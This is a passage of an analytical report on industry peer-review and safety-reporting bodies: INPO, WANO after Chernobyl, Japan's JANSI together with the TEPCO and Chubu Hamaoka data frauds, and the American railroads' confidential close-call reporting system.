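The best case for INPO starts with the timing, since plants improved fastest in the late 1980s, when INPO had begun rating them and its training standards were taking hold. Training staff at American plants grew eightfold between 1979 and 1989, and full-scale control-room simulators increased from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988. At the 47 reactors in the study by David and colleagues, unplanned outages attributed to operator error fell from about 49 a year before 1980 to about 10 a year in 1986–91. These outages fell more steeply than those caused by equipment failures, as one would expect if training had improved, but outages with no clear cause became slightly more common and may include some operator errors.

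INPO could also plausibly have produced these results. Much of the difference between plants came from how companies ran them, and INPO could show a weak company what a stronger one did. The NRC could order improvements, but most of its inspectors had never run a commercial plant. INPO also identified the decline at Peach Bottom while the plant's outage figures still looked fairly good.

The strongest argument against crediting INPO is that the NRC could have caused nearly all of the improvement. The NRC also required better training and, unlike INPO, had the power to keep a bad plant closed. At Peach Bottom, INPO's private warnings achieved little until the NRC shut the plant. David and colleagues themselves describe the efforts after the accident as led by the NRC. The gains that followed the sale of reactors also weaken the case for INPO, because those plants had spent about twenty years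 under its guidance and new owners with a stronger profit motive still found substantial improvements to make.

INPO probably made a real contribution to reliability in the 1980s and 1990s, but nobody has shown how large it was. Dividing the credit between INPO and the NRC may be impossible even in principle. If companies followed INPO's advice because they feared the NRC, and the NRC's demands worked because INPO showed companies how to meet them, then removing either would have lost much of the benefit of both. The evidence that INPO reduced the risk of a meltdown is weaker still, and depends mostly on whether its inspectors find dangers that don't show up in the performance figures.

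INPO could help answer the question by giving independent researchers its old ratings and the dates of its visits. They could then test whether plants improved more after strong criticism than after mild criticism, and whether low ratings predicted serious events. INPO has more than forty years of evaluations, and many of the plants and managers retired long ago, so it could do this without exposing any plant's current weaknesses.

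## WANO: sharing between nuclear operators across borders after Chernobyl

INPO had no say over Soviet reactors. On 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine. The accident spread radioactive material far into Europe and damaged support for nuclear power even in countries with quite different reactors. The Netherlands, for example, dropped its plans for two new ones (Washington, *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*). In 1989, the world's nuclear operators founded WANO, which uses many of INPO's methods but has much less power over its members.

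### What Soviet operators did not know

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design. In 1975 an RBMK at the Leningrad plant had a serious accident. According to the blog post *The Soviet Union’s pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, part of the core melted, and the authorities kept such accidents secret even from the industry's managers and operators. A blog is a weak source, but the historians Sheretyuk and Karpukhina also treat the Leningrad accident as a precursor of Chernobyl.

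Operators did receive new rules after 1975. According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, they had to keep the equivalent of a minimum number of control rods inside the reactor. Below 26 rods they needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut down. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the rules were meant to keep the power evenly spread through the core. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation of governments, later concluded that they did not know the more important reason. With few rods inserted, extra steam in the cooling water could raise the reactor's power sharply, which would produce still more steam. On the night of the accident the crew went below the limit, probably without knowing how few rods remained.

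Another fault was disclosed before the accident. Control rods entering the core from their highest position could briefly increase the power instead of reducing it. Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident* dates the discovery to December 1983, during tests of new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's own Unit 4. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised to change the design, but he made no changes, and nobody added the precautions he recommended to the operating instructions. According to the IAEA, many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. The crew's attempted emergency shutdown in 1986 may have been the decisive factor in the explosion.

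Secrecy was therefore only part of the problem. The 1983 warning, like many of those at Davis-Besse, reached people who could have used it, but they thought the danger was remote. An international body that only circulated reports might not have changed their minds.

### The founding of WANO

Senior executives from 29 countries met in Paris in October 1987, and almost all of them agreed to create an international safety organisation. The new organisation, WANO, held its inaugural meeting in Moscow on 15 May 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* reported that nearly all of the 150 nuclear plant operators in 31 countries had come to sign the charter. Lord Marshall, the head of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board and WANO's first chairman, told them it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us."

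WANO spent its first seven years mainly on getting people at eastern European and western plants to talk to each other, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Good is not good enough*. WANO now has more than 125 members, which run more than 460 reactors.

### How WANO works

WANO has an office in London and regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, each with its own governing board. Zack Pate, who led INPO before becoming WANO's chairman, explained the arrangement to American regulators in the NRC's *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002). Members often choose a centre because of their technology. Romania, for example, joined Atlanta because its plant used a Canadian design and Canada was a member there. Pate said the regions had been invaluable in overcoming differences of language and culture.

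WANO added peer reviews to its original programmes. An international team carried out the first at Paks, in Hungary, in 1992, and favourable accounts from the early hosts persuaded others to volunteer. By 2002 WANO had completed 187, including some repeat visits. It aimed for every plant to have a WANO review at least every six years, and some other external review at least every three.

Pate described a typical team at a Russian-designed plant in Finland. Of about 16 reviewers, nine came from the Moscow centre's region and the rest from the other three centres' regions. About 12 spoke Russian and could talk to the plant's operators without an interpreter. Pate thought that roughly half the benefit of a review came from the plant's preparations for it, and that the reviewers also took useful ideas home. The review can also find weaknesses the plant did not expect. In 2003 a senior manager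 at the South Ukraine plant said he had been quite sure of its fire protection until the team found significant room for improvement (WANO, 2003).

WANO also circulates two main kinds of event report, which WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* describes. An SOER contains recommendations that WANO expects members to carry out, and review teams later check how well they have done so. A Significant Event Report is advisory. WANO issued its first SOER in 1998, nine years after its founding.

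Members send performance data to a central database, where they can compare themselves with other plants. Pate found that this strongly motivated managers. Those who saw their plant in the bottom quarter would contact better performers for advice without prompting from WANO. Between 1990 and 2001, the bottom quarter's score on a combined index rose from 42.5 to 78.9. As with INPO, it is hard to say how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. The comparison also relies on honest data, and Pate told the NRC that WANO had found errors but no sign of deliberate misreporting.

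Technical support missions help plants solve particular problems or assess themselves. But in 2002 WANO did little to help members in serious difficulty, whereas INPO routinely visits plants in that position. Pate said the regions were responsible for this help and had to find people who shared the plant's language and culture.

### Reviews and reports between governments

The IAEA has sent its own teams to nuclear plants since the early 1980s. Its review missions look similar to WANO's, but they work through governments:

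| | WANO peer review | IAEA review mission |
|---|---|---|
| Who invites the team | The operator | The government |
| Who is on the team | Mainly people from other operators | IAEA staff, regulators and people from nuclear plants |
| Who receives the report | The operator, which may show it to its regulator | The national authorities |
| Who decides what to do | The operator, under pressure from its peers | The government |

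Some IAEA teams have advised that it would be imprudent to keep a reactor running without safety improvements, but they could not close it. Washington cites the criticism that governments often ignore the recommendations, perhaps because they want to be told their reactors are safe more than they want advice. One proposed remedy was to refuse a mission unless the government agreed to let the team return and check. The IAEA must also promote nuclear energy, which may conflict with insisting on expensive safety measures.

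After Three Mile Island, the IAEA set up a system for governments to report events at their plants, which it now runs with the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly richer countries. The system received 258 reports in 2012–14, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience*, and 246 in the next three years, according to PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience*. That is about 84 a year across all participating countries, while American plants alone were filing more than 2,000 entries a year with INPO by 2007.

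The comparison is not entirely fair, because the intergovernmental system is meant for selected events and national systems have a lower threshold. But some countries also contribute far less than their number of plants would suggest. GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety* attributes this to local organisational problems. Outsiders cannot easily check this. Kastchiev, Kromp and colleagues (2007), in *Residual Risk*, a study commissioned by a Green member of the European Parliament, say the IAEA did not reply to their repeated requests for information.

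### Why WANO has less power than INPO

WANO's members, unlike INPO's, have no common insurer or regulator. They work under dozens of legal systems, and Pate told the NRC that regulators in some countries lacked independence or authority.

Governments also own many members, and may need the electricity too badly to shut a weak plant. Armenia restarted a reactor that it had closed after an earthquake in 1988, and had brownouts whenever the reactor stopped. Pate had feared that the staff would keep it running even when it was unsafe. After visiting, he thought that their sense of the plant's importance had made them more careful. That is one visitor's impression, and it leaves open what WANO could have done if the staff had been careless.

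In 2002 WANO did not grade most plants. Members could ask for a score like INPO's after a review, but only about a quarter of the countries did.

WANO has taken a safety concern outside its membership at least once. Early in Pate's chairmanship, which began in 1997, a review team found what he called "really troublesome situations" at Chernobyl's Unit 3, which was still running. WANO's board asked the operator to give the IAEA a summary of the review, and informed safety officials from the G7 countries. The American vice president, Al Gore, then wrote to Ukraine's president to encourage improvements. WANO had to rely on diplomacy, whereas at Peach Bottom INPO could appeal to the company's directors while the NRC kept the plant closed.

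Event reporting is another weakness. WANO described a "steady increase" in reports in 2003, but the total can rise while some plants report nothing, and there seems to be no public count of those plants. A plant with no reports may be unusually safe, or its managers may be overlooking problems or hiding them. Outsiders cannot tell which, though WANO can find out by sending a team.

### The warnings of 2003

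At WANO's general meeting in Berlin in October 2003, its leaders spoke frankly about a recent run of serious events. The chairman, Hajimu Maeda, warned of a "loss of motivation to learn from others." Sig Berg, the managing director, presented a study of the events' common features, including long-standing equipment faults and pressure to keep producing. He called a plant's mistaken belief that it was still performing well "most deadly of all."

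At the German plant Philippsburg, staff had become isolated after 17 successful years. They did not know that other plants routinely checked that safety systems were ready before continuing a reactor startup, and they had learned nothing from trouble with the same valve a year earlier. FirstEnergy's Robert Saunders admitted that Davis-Besse, where people from other plants had once come to learn, had become arrogant and dismissive of criticism.

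A manager from the British plant Sizewell B went further in WANO's magazine, arguing that a plant with ten good years was probably at risk. But by 2003 most plants had good records, so most serious events would have happened at good performers even if success did not make staff complacent. The accounts of how staff at particular plants stopped listening are better evidence that it does.

The most awkward case for WANO was Paks, the site of its first peer review. The plant's managers had been active and conscientious members, yet in April 2003 fuel was seriously damaged in badly designed cleaning equipment. The plant had relied too heavily on a well-known contractor and had not independently supervised its work.

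British Energy showed that a company can ask for criticism and still be slow to act on it. In 2001 it became the first company to invite WANO to review its head office as well as its plants. The company itself said that the areas needing improvement were "just about everything", and a follow-up visit two years later found progress "unacceptably slow". The company was also close to insolvency, which probably contributed to the slow progress.

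Other members had benefited from sharing. Duke Power, an American company, had used French experience of cracked vessel heads from the early 1990s to deal with the problem that Davis-Besse neglected. But in 2005 a later chairman, William Cavanaugh, still warned members that a serious accident anywhere could set back the industry's revival by 15 or 20 years, according to Nuclear Engineering International. He was also concerned that not all senior executives took safety seriously enough, according to an IAEA speech.

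### Reforms after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. WANO issued its first report with recommendations six days after the accident and set up a commission of senior executives to review its own work. WANO's members unanimously adopted the commission's five recommendations at a general meeting in Shenzhen, China.

The most concrete change was to review every plant at least every four years instead of every six. *WANO actions to reinforce the Operators Safety Culture worldwide* (Régaldo, 2013) adds that every team would now include international experts. The reforms also widened WANO's work. In a presentation during the commission's deliberations, Felgate expected reviews to cover emergency preparedness and fuel storage at plants, with some attention to design.

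WANO also expanded its reviews of reactors about to start up, which it had first carried out at two Ukrainian plants in 2003. New reactors carry particular risks because their staff have little experience running them. Chernobyl's Unit 4 was less than two and a half years old when it exploded. A review before start-up also lets the owner fix problems without losing production.

The public record suggests that members accepted the new obligations. All of them responded to WANO's reports on Fukushima, and Régaldo said that some of the resulting recommendations were mandatory. WANO's *2014 Year-End Highlights Report* counts 46 reviews of operating plants that year. At that rate WANO would review 184 plants in four years, close to the roughly 200 that Pate had counted in 2002. Every member had also agreed to a review of its head office by the end of 2017. However, these figures don't show how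 many plants fixed the problems that reviews found.

With INPO's help, WANO has also begun to monitor members more regularly between reviews, as INPO does. In World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*, the outgoing chairman, Tom Mitchell, said WANO planned to have the new system fully in place by the end of 2025.

### What the war in Ukraine has done to the club

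The Moscow centre brought together operators of Russian-designed reactors, including those in Russia and Ukraine. In May 2003 a deputy chief engineer from South Ukraine helped review the Balakovo plant in Russia. A few weeks later Russians helped review his plant. Rosenergoatom, Russia's state-owned operator, supplied WANO's president in 2003 and again in 2012.

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and its troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant the following month. Jeff Place of INPO told Gallier in January 2026 that several companies, which he did not name, had moved from the Moscow centre to Paris because of the war. The Paris centre took on so many plants that INPO has lent it staff.

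A peer review depends on staff pointing out their plant's weaknesses to visitors. In peacetime, a visitor who learns that a plant has poor fire protection or unreliable backup power can help to improve it, but in wartime the same information could help someone attack the plant. Both countries would still suffer from a major accident, but this shared fate no longer gives either side a good reason to trust the other's reviewers.

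The companies that left the Moscow centre also have less contact with the operators most experienced with Russian designs, although they can still learn from one another in the Paris centre. Those that stayed may receive fewer critical visitors. Pate noticed in 2002 that regions sometimes filled their teams with their own people. The requirement for international experts works only if those experts are willing to go and the host is willing to speak openly to them.

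WANO could try to exclude Russian operators, but it would then know less about their reactors. INPO faces the same difficulty in suspending a weak member. WANO has kept its Moscow centre. Mitchell said that the organisation had "remained united" through the war, which seems fair as a description of its membership. The regional structure let companies distance themselves from their Russian peers without leaving WANO. It is much harder to tell from outside whether Russian and other members still speak as frankly to each other.

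### A new centre in Shanghai

WANO is setting up a fifth centre, in China. The state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation and WANO came up with the idea in 2013, and Chinese ministries supported it, according to China Daily's *CNNC and WANO initiate fifth center in Shanghai* (2017). WANO's members voted for an office there in 2019. China Daily's *WANO’s members vote to establish a new Branch Office and Support Centre* (2019) sets out three stages: a branch under London's control, a support centre that London still manages, and a full regional centre if members approve it in another vote. WANO's *Shanghai Office* puts the project in the second stage, with 68 staff.

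China is building many reactors, and a nearby centre could supply reviewers who speak the operators' language. China previously belonged to both the Paris and Tokyo centres, which exposed its plants to foreign criticism. A centre where one government owns most of the companies might be more reluctant to criticise them. The Pudong government's *World Association of Nuclear Operators opens office in Pudong* (2020) also presents the office as supporting the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment abroad, and the country's role in the nuclear industry. WANO can limit the risk by sending reviewers from other regions and keeping some control in London. Its members will have the most leverage to insist on these measures before they vote to make Shanghai a full centre.

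## Japan: self-regulation before Fukushima and the body that replaced it

Japan's nuclear companies had belonged to WANO for more than twenty years when the tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. They also had their own peer-sharing body, the second in twelve years. Neither WANO nor the Japanese body persuaded the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), to protect the emergency power supply from a large flood. In 2012 the industry replaced the Japanese body with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI), which it modelled on INPO.

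### Two bodies with little power

On 30 September 1999, workers at a fuel-processing plant in Tokaimura, north-east of Tokyo, poured too much uranium solution into a tank and set off a nuclear chain reaction. Two of them died. The accident showed the power companies that a small supplier could damage the whole industry's reputation.

They responded by setting up the Nuclear Safety Network with other nuclear businesses. According to World Nuclear News' *Japanese industry bolsters nuclear safety cooperation*, the network promoted safety culture, carried out peer reviews and circulated safety information. In 2005 it became a division of the new Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI). Another division took over the analysis of operating experience from the power industry's research institute.

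These bodies could ask a company to admit reviewers, report its faults and consider their advice, but they had few ways to press a company that ignored them. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* describes JANTI's reviews as "tailored to the corporate structure". INPO, by contrast, refers neglected problems to a governing body of chief executives. Japan's industry began rating its plants only in 2016. JANTI had 123 member companies by 2012, but only about ten ran power reactors.

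Nine of those ten were regional power companies, each with a monopoly over household customers in its own area. These nine owned most of the tenth. They agreed on common positions through the Federation of Electric Power Companies, which also represented them to the government. An executive who criticised another company's plant would have weakened their shared position and perhaps invited criticism in return.

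Monopoly cannot be the whole explanation, because most American utilities were also regional monopolies when they founded INPO, and King and Lenox thought limited competition had helped it. But INPO does no lobbying, and the NRC could close a plant whose owner defied its peers, whereas Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The companies' shared fate may even have discouraged openness. If one company's admitting a fault would cause trouble for all of them, and the regulator is unlikely to find the fault itself, the other companies may prefer not to hear about it.

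### TEPCO's falsified inspections

In July 2000 Kei Sugaoka, a former General Electric inspector, told the Japanese government that TEPCO had concealed damage to a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. The regulator took two years to deal with the case and gave Sugaoka's name to TEPCO. In August 2002 the regulator and the company disclosed 29 suspected cases of false or incomplete inspection and repair records at three plants, dating from the late 1980s and the 1990s. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for inspections.

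TEPCO's engineers had judged many of the cracks harmless, and they may often have been right. But Japan had no accepted procedure for running a reactor with a small known flaw, so recording a crack honestly could lead to a long shutdown and an expensive repair. Every company with an ageing reactor was likely to face this problem. The companies could have discussed it through the Nuclear Safety Network and jointly asked the government for a workable rule, which they got only after the scandal.

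Worse cover-ups emerged when the government ordered the power companies to search their records. In March 2007 Hokuriku Electric admitted that three control rods had slipped out of position at its Shika plant in June 1999, starting a chain reaction that lasted about 15 minutes in a reactor that was supposed to be shut down. TEPCO then disclosed a similar event at Fukushima Daiichi in 1978 that lasted more than seven hours. If TEPCO had warned other companies with the same type of reactor, Hokuriku would have had a good chance of avoiding its own event two decades later. JANTI's analysts could not have helped, since they could study only the events that companies reported.

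### The flood at Le Blayais

On the night of 27 December 1999, a storm drove water over the dykes at Le Blayais, a French plant on the Gironde estuary. The flood disabled pumps and other safety equipment at two of the four reactors, and the storm cut part of the outside power supply. The crew kept the reactors under control. The operator, Électricité de France, raised the dykes and reassessed flood protection at its other plants.

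Fukushima Daiichi had similar weaknesses. Most of its emergency generators and much of its electrical equipment were in basements. The four oldest reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea, and since 2002 TEPCO had expected a tsunami of no more than about 6 metres. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that one could exceed 15 metres. Managers asked for further study, and the company did not report that figure to the regulator until 7 March 2011. Four days later an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded generators and switchgear. Three reactors melted down. One generator at Unit 6 stood above the water and kept working, and staff used it to cool Units 5 and 6.

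James Acton and Mark Hibbs, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) that TEPCO and the regulator had fallen short of international standards by paying too little attention to evidence that very large tsunamis hit the region about once in a thousand years, and by not following up the computer modelling. They thought the plant might have avoided a major accident if TEPCO had made improvements like those European operators made after Le Blayais, such as moving emergency power supplies to higher ground or into watertight rooms. They suggested that a preoccupation with earthquakes had distracted the Japanese industry from other dangers, and that many people in it believed a severe accident was impossible.

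Applying the lesson of Le Blayais would probably have reduced the damage at Fukushima, although it is less certain that it would have prevented the meltdowns. A plant with protected generators does not need to predict the height of the water exactly. But a storm on a French estuary gives no clue to how high a Pacific tsunami might be, and doors at Fukushima would have had to withstand a much more violent flood.

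An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power. The regulator had also learned of measures that American plants adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to cope with a loss of power and cooling, but had not told Japanese operators about them. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them.

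The commission called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It also criticised the power companies' federation for resisting stricter rules on its members' behalf. The companies could therefore act together effectively, but they did so to oppose the sort of change a good peer reviewer would have recommended.

In the preface to the English edition, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, traced the disaster to Japanese culture, including a reflexive obedience to authority. That explanation is hard to accept because other Japanese operators were better prepared. Tohoku Electric had built its Onagawa plant almost 15 metres above the sea, and the plant shut down safely even though it was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi. At Tokai, another operator had recently raised the wall around its seawater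 pumps, and two of the plant's three emergency generators kept working. TEPCO could have learned as much from these operators as from France.

### What JANSI copied from INPO

The industry founded JANSI in November 2012, building on JANTI's organisation. In its presentation on the new body, JANSI (2013) asked whether operators had been working to improve safety or had been content to comply with the regulations. The Kemeny Commission had criticised American companies in much the same way after Three Mile Island.

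The Japan Atomic Energy Commission lists JANSI's five principles as involvement of chief executives, a focus on nuclear safety, industry support, accountability and independence. A JANSI review team spends about two weeks at a plant and includes people from other Japanese operators and from abroad. The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive, and the heads of the other companies then discuss them. JANSI returns two years later to check on progress. JANSI had carried out 21 peer reviews since its founding, according to its *Annual Report 2020*.

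JANSI at first tried to protect its independence by keeping the power companies' chief executives off its board. Its directors were power company vice-presidents from outside the nuclear divisions, vice-presidents of manufacturers, and independent experts. In 2018 JANSI gave the seats to the chief executives of the power companies and of Japan Nuclear Fuel, which handles nuclear fuel and waste. It also brought in Webster, formerly of INPO, as chairman. The new board made JANSI somewhat less independent of its members, but vice-presidents could hardly have put much pressure on another company's chief executive.

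| | INPO | JANSI |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest measure | Suspending a company's membership | Recommending that a company shut its plant |
| Insurance | The industry's insurer receives the evaluations | In 2015, JANSI planned to give its ratings to insurers |
| Reports of faults | Members share a private database | The public can read a database of Japanese events |
| Regulator's access to reviews | NRC staff can read them but do not normally keep copies | JANSI and the regulator were still discussing it in 2021 |

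*JANSI's Efforts toward Voluntary Improvement of Nuclear Safety* (Fujie, 2015), a presentation by JANSI's president to a government working group, describes the insurance plan. JANSI would grade each plant from A to E, based on its operating results and review findings. It would honour the best plants at a meeting of chief executives and send the grades to the Japanese nuclear insurance pool, which would consider them when setting property insurance premiums. JANSI began grading plants in 2016 and later gave awards. Its 2020 report explains that the operators' chief executives see the grades at a closed meeting, as a form of peer pressure, but mentions no effect on premiums.

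JANSI also looks for lessons from abroad that Japanese plants need. By early 2021 it had collected about 47,000 foreign reports and 4,000 Japanese ones, and had used them to produce 20 documents on important events and ten shorter alerts. Lessons from an event like the flood at Le Blayais would now be much more likely to reach every Japanese operator in a usable form, but the operators would still have to act on them, which TEPCO failed to do.

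### Intruders at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

JANSI reviewed TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in two parts between April 2018 and March 2020, and also assessed its safety culture. In September 2020 an employee there used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. TEPCO discovered the breach and told the regulator. Early in 2021 TEPCO reported failures in its intruder-detection equipment, and government inspectors found that the company had not put adequate substitutes in place.

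The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent body, had replaced the old regulator in 2012. It gave the failures its most serious rating and in April 2021 barred TEPCO from moving fuel at the plant. The ban prevented a restart until the NRA lifted it in December 2023.

The identity-card breach happened after JANSI's reviewers visited, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing it. The subjects JANSI lists for its peer reviews include operations, maintenance and fire protection, but not security. Its assessment of the plant's culture is more open to criticism, because guards who let a doubtful card through and managers who tolerate broken detectors suggest that staff were careless about rules more widely. But reviewers might easily miss this in a short series of interviews, and the public cannot read what JANSI told TEPCO.

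### Earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant is on a stretch of coast where scientists expect a very large earthquake. The company shut the plant at the government's request after Fukushima. To restart two of the reactors, it had to convince the NRA that they could withstand the strongest shaking likely at the site.

Chubu told the NRA that it had generated sets of 20 simulated earthquake waves and chosen from each set the wave closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that staff instead chose the wave they wanted first, then selected 19 others that made it look average. To illustrate with invented numbers, if honest simulations gave an average strength of 1,000, staff who wanted 800 could run many simulations, keep 19 results scattered around 800, and present the chosen wave as typical. A committee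 of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments under suspicion.

Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) explains that a lower figure could save money on reinforcement and shorten construction. The NRA broadly accepted Chubu's figure in 2023. The manipulation had begun by about 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), and senior managers had dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and 2021.

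A whistleblower finally reached the NRA in February 2025 through a reporting system under nuclear law. According to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*, the NRA questioned the company for months and kept the case quiet, partly to protect the whistleblower. Chubu confirmed the fraud in December and made it public in January 2026. In September it withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman resigned. Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that the company later disciplined seven former executives. It asked Satoru Katsuno, president during the misconduct, to return half of six months' pay.

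JANSI had peer-reviewed Hamaoka and assessed its safety culture in the year to March 2020, when the manipulation had begun at least seven years earlier. The following year it finished reviewing Unit 4's protection against the accidents that the plant was designed to handle. None of this exposed the fraud. The reviewers were probably not checking how Chubu had selected its earthquake waves, and JANSI did not extend its safety-culture interviews to companies' head offices until after it had assessed Hamaoka.

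The NRA also missed the fraud, despite examining the application for years. In an *Address to the JANSI Annual Conference 2026*, NRA commissioner Sugiyama (2026) acknowledged criticism of the regulator but doubted that it could realistically review applications on the assumption that they contained lies. Sugiyama also thought peer review of the information in applications would be hard to achieve.

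### Missing conditions, or too little time

One criticism of JANSI is that Japan copied INPO's procedures without the conditions that made them work. The strongest evidence is that JANSI's grades are not linked to insurance, since a company can more easily accept a poor grade that costs it nothing. Japan's regulator, the NRA, is now willing to keep a plant closed, so this criticism applies less to JANSI than to the bodies that existed before 2011. But the NRA cannot use JANSI's reviews to decide where to inspect unless it can read them.

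Involving chief executives may also have a different effect in Japan. INPO relies on them to spend money on safety and to put pressure on one another. At Chubu, senior managers made an early restart a priority and harshly reprimanded the team handling the application for its slow progress, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026). The investigators thought this might have pushed staff into wrongdoing. Every other company with an idle reactor has a similar reason to hurry, so their chief executives may be slow to question one another about pressure that all of them are applying.

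The other view is that there is still too little evidence to tell whether JANSI has made Japan's operating reactors safer. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 15 had resumed operation by September 2026. JANSI designed its grades for operating plants, and reviewers at an idle plant cannot watch a crew run the reactor. INPO had existed for 22 years when workers found the hole at Davis-Besse, so one serious failure does not show that a peer-sharing body is useless.

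However, more time alone would not have exposed the fraud at Hamaoka, because JANSI's reviewers could have made many more visits without examining the calculations. ATENA (2026), a separate association that represents the industry in talks with the regulator, is working on a standard process for determining the earthquake a plant must withstand. A standard would make it harder for a company to defend an unusual method, but Chubu had described a reasonable method to the NRA and then secretly used another.

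Insiders exposed both the TEPCO and the Chubu frauds by going to the government. At Chubu, people had already tried to raise the problem inside the company, with managers who also wanted the reactors to restart. JANSI promises confidentiality so that staff will speak frankly to its reviewers, but a reviewer visits a plant for two weeks every few years, and an employee may need somewhere to report a problem between visits.

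## The American rail close-call system: pilots, results and the freight railroads' refusal

Since 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, has sponsored the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which lets American railway workers report problems without waiting for an inspector's visit. Workers now send their reports to NASA, which has run a similar system for aviation since 1976. If a report meets certain conditions, the railroad is not allowed to punish the worker who sent it. C3RS has spread among passenger railroads and small freight railroads. The largest freight railroads all promised to join in 2023 but have run only limited trials.

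### Why workers kept quiet

In 2002 FRA noticed that accidents caused by human error had hardly declined in ten years. Its database recorded what happened in each accident but not why, and the people who knew why had reasons not to say. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, trace this reluctance partly to the law on injuries.

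Under the Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908, an injured railway worker must prove that the railroad was negligent to receive compensation, and the amount is reduced by the worker's own share of the blame. In a hypothetical case where a court values an injury at $1 million and finds the worker 40 percent to blame, the worker receives $600,000. If the railroad can shift another 10 percentage points of the blame to the worker, it saves $100,000. Both sides therefore gain by blaming each other, and anyone who gives a frank account of an accident may lose money by doing so.

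Fear of discipline had a similar effect. Railroad managers traditionally punished people who broke safety rules. At one railroad that later tried C3RS, crews who damaged a switch by running a train through it when it was set wrongly sometimes repaired the switch themselves so that managers would not find out. They were not qualified to do this, and a bad repair could derail the next train.

FRA proposed that railroads give up some of their power to punish in exchange for information. Railroads, unions and FRA spent two years negotiating a model agreement. They had to settle which mistakes it would cover, how soon a worker had to report them, and whether one report would protect a whole crew.

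### One report from start to finish

Each participating railroad signs its own agreement with FRA and, usually, with its unions. A recent example is the Federal Railroad Administration's *Confidential Close Call Reporting System Pilot Program Implementing Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), which covers some workers at Norfolk Southern, a large freight railroad. Suppose an engineer there drives a train too fast through a temporary speed restriction at 3 a.m. on a Tuesday, and neither a manager nor an automatic system notices. The report would go through six steps:

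1. The engineer sends NASA an account of the event before 3 a.m. on Thursday.
2. A NASA analyst checks that the report qualifies and may telephone for more detail. NASA posts the engineer a receipt, which is proof of having reported, and keeps no record of the engineer's name.
3. NASA combines the report with any others about the same event. It removes names and any detail that would narrow the possible authors to one or two people. If it cannot hide the author's identity, it does not pass the report on.
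4. The railroad's review team studies what remains. The team has equal numbers of managers and union members, plus FRA staff, normally a regional inspector. They keep asking why the event happened until they reach causes that the railroad can fix, such as a badly placed sign.
5. The team recommends a corrective action. A second group, which includes more senior managers, can accept, change or reject it.
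6. NASA adds a version of the report to a public database, without the railroad's name.

*Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found that NASA took 30 to 90 days to pass on a report. NASA holds every report for at least 30 days so that managers cannot easily work out who was on duty. For urgent hazards, it now sends the railroad a separate warning, which can take up to five days. Only 50 to 60 percent of workers respond when NASA phones them for more detail, perhaps because the call comes from an unknown number.

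Removing names from a report does not always hide who wrote it. At a very small railroad, a manager may be able to guess from the time of day and the type of job. Removing more detail would protect the worker better but make it harder for the review team to find the cause.

### What the protection covers

Under the Norfolk Southern agreement, the company may not discipline a worker for a qualifying event, not even with a written warning. FRA will not fine the worker or the company for the event, and with FRA's permission the company does not have to revoke the certificate that engineers and conductors need for their jobs. These protections apply even if a manager later finds the event in the train's recorder data. The company also cannot use the report to punish a colleague mentioned in it.

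The protection does not cover:

- events that injured someone, released hazardous material or caused damage above FRA's reporting threshold
- wilful violations, crimes, and alcohol or drug use
- violations that a manager or inspector saw as they happened, and some that an automatic train-control system reported to managers
- mistakes that happened because the worker was using a phone or other device without permission
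- damage or hazards that the worker should have reported to a manager but did not.

These exclusions mostly limit the protection to honest mistakes that did little harm, many of which the company would not otherwise have discovered. However, automatic systems now catch mistakes, such as speeding, that only the crew would once have known about. As these systems improve, workers will have fewer mistakes they can report in exchange for protection, unless railroads and unions change their agreements.

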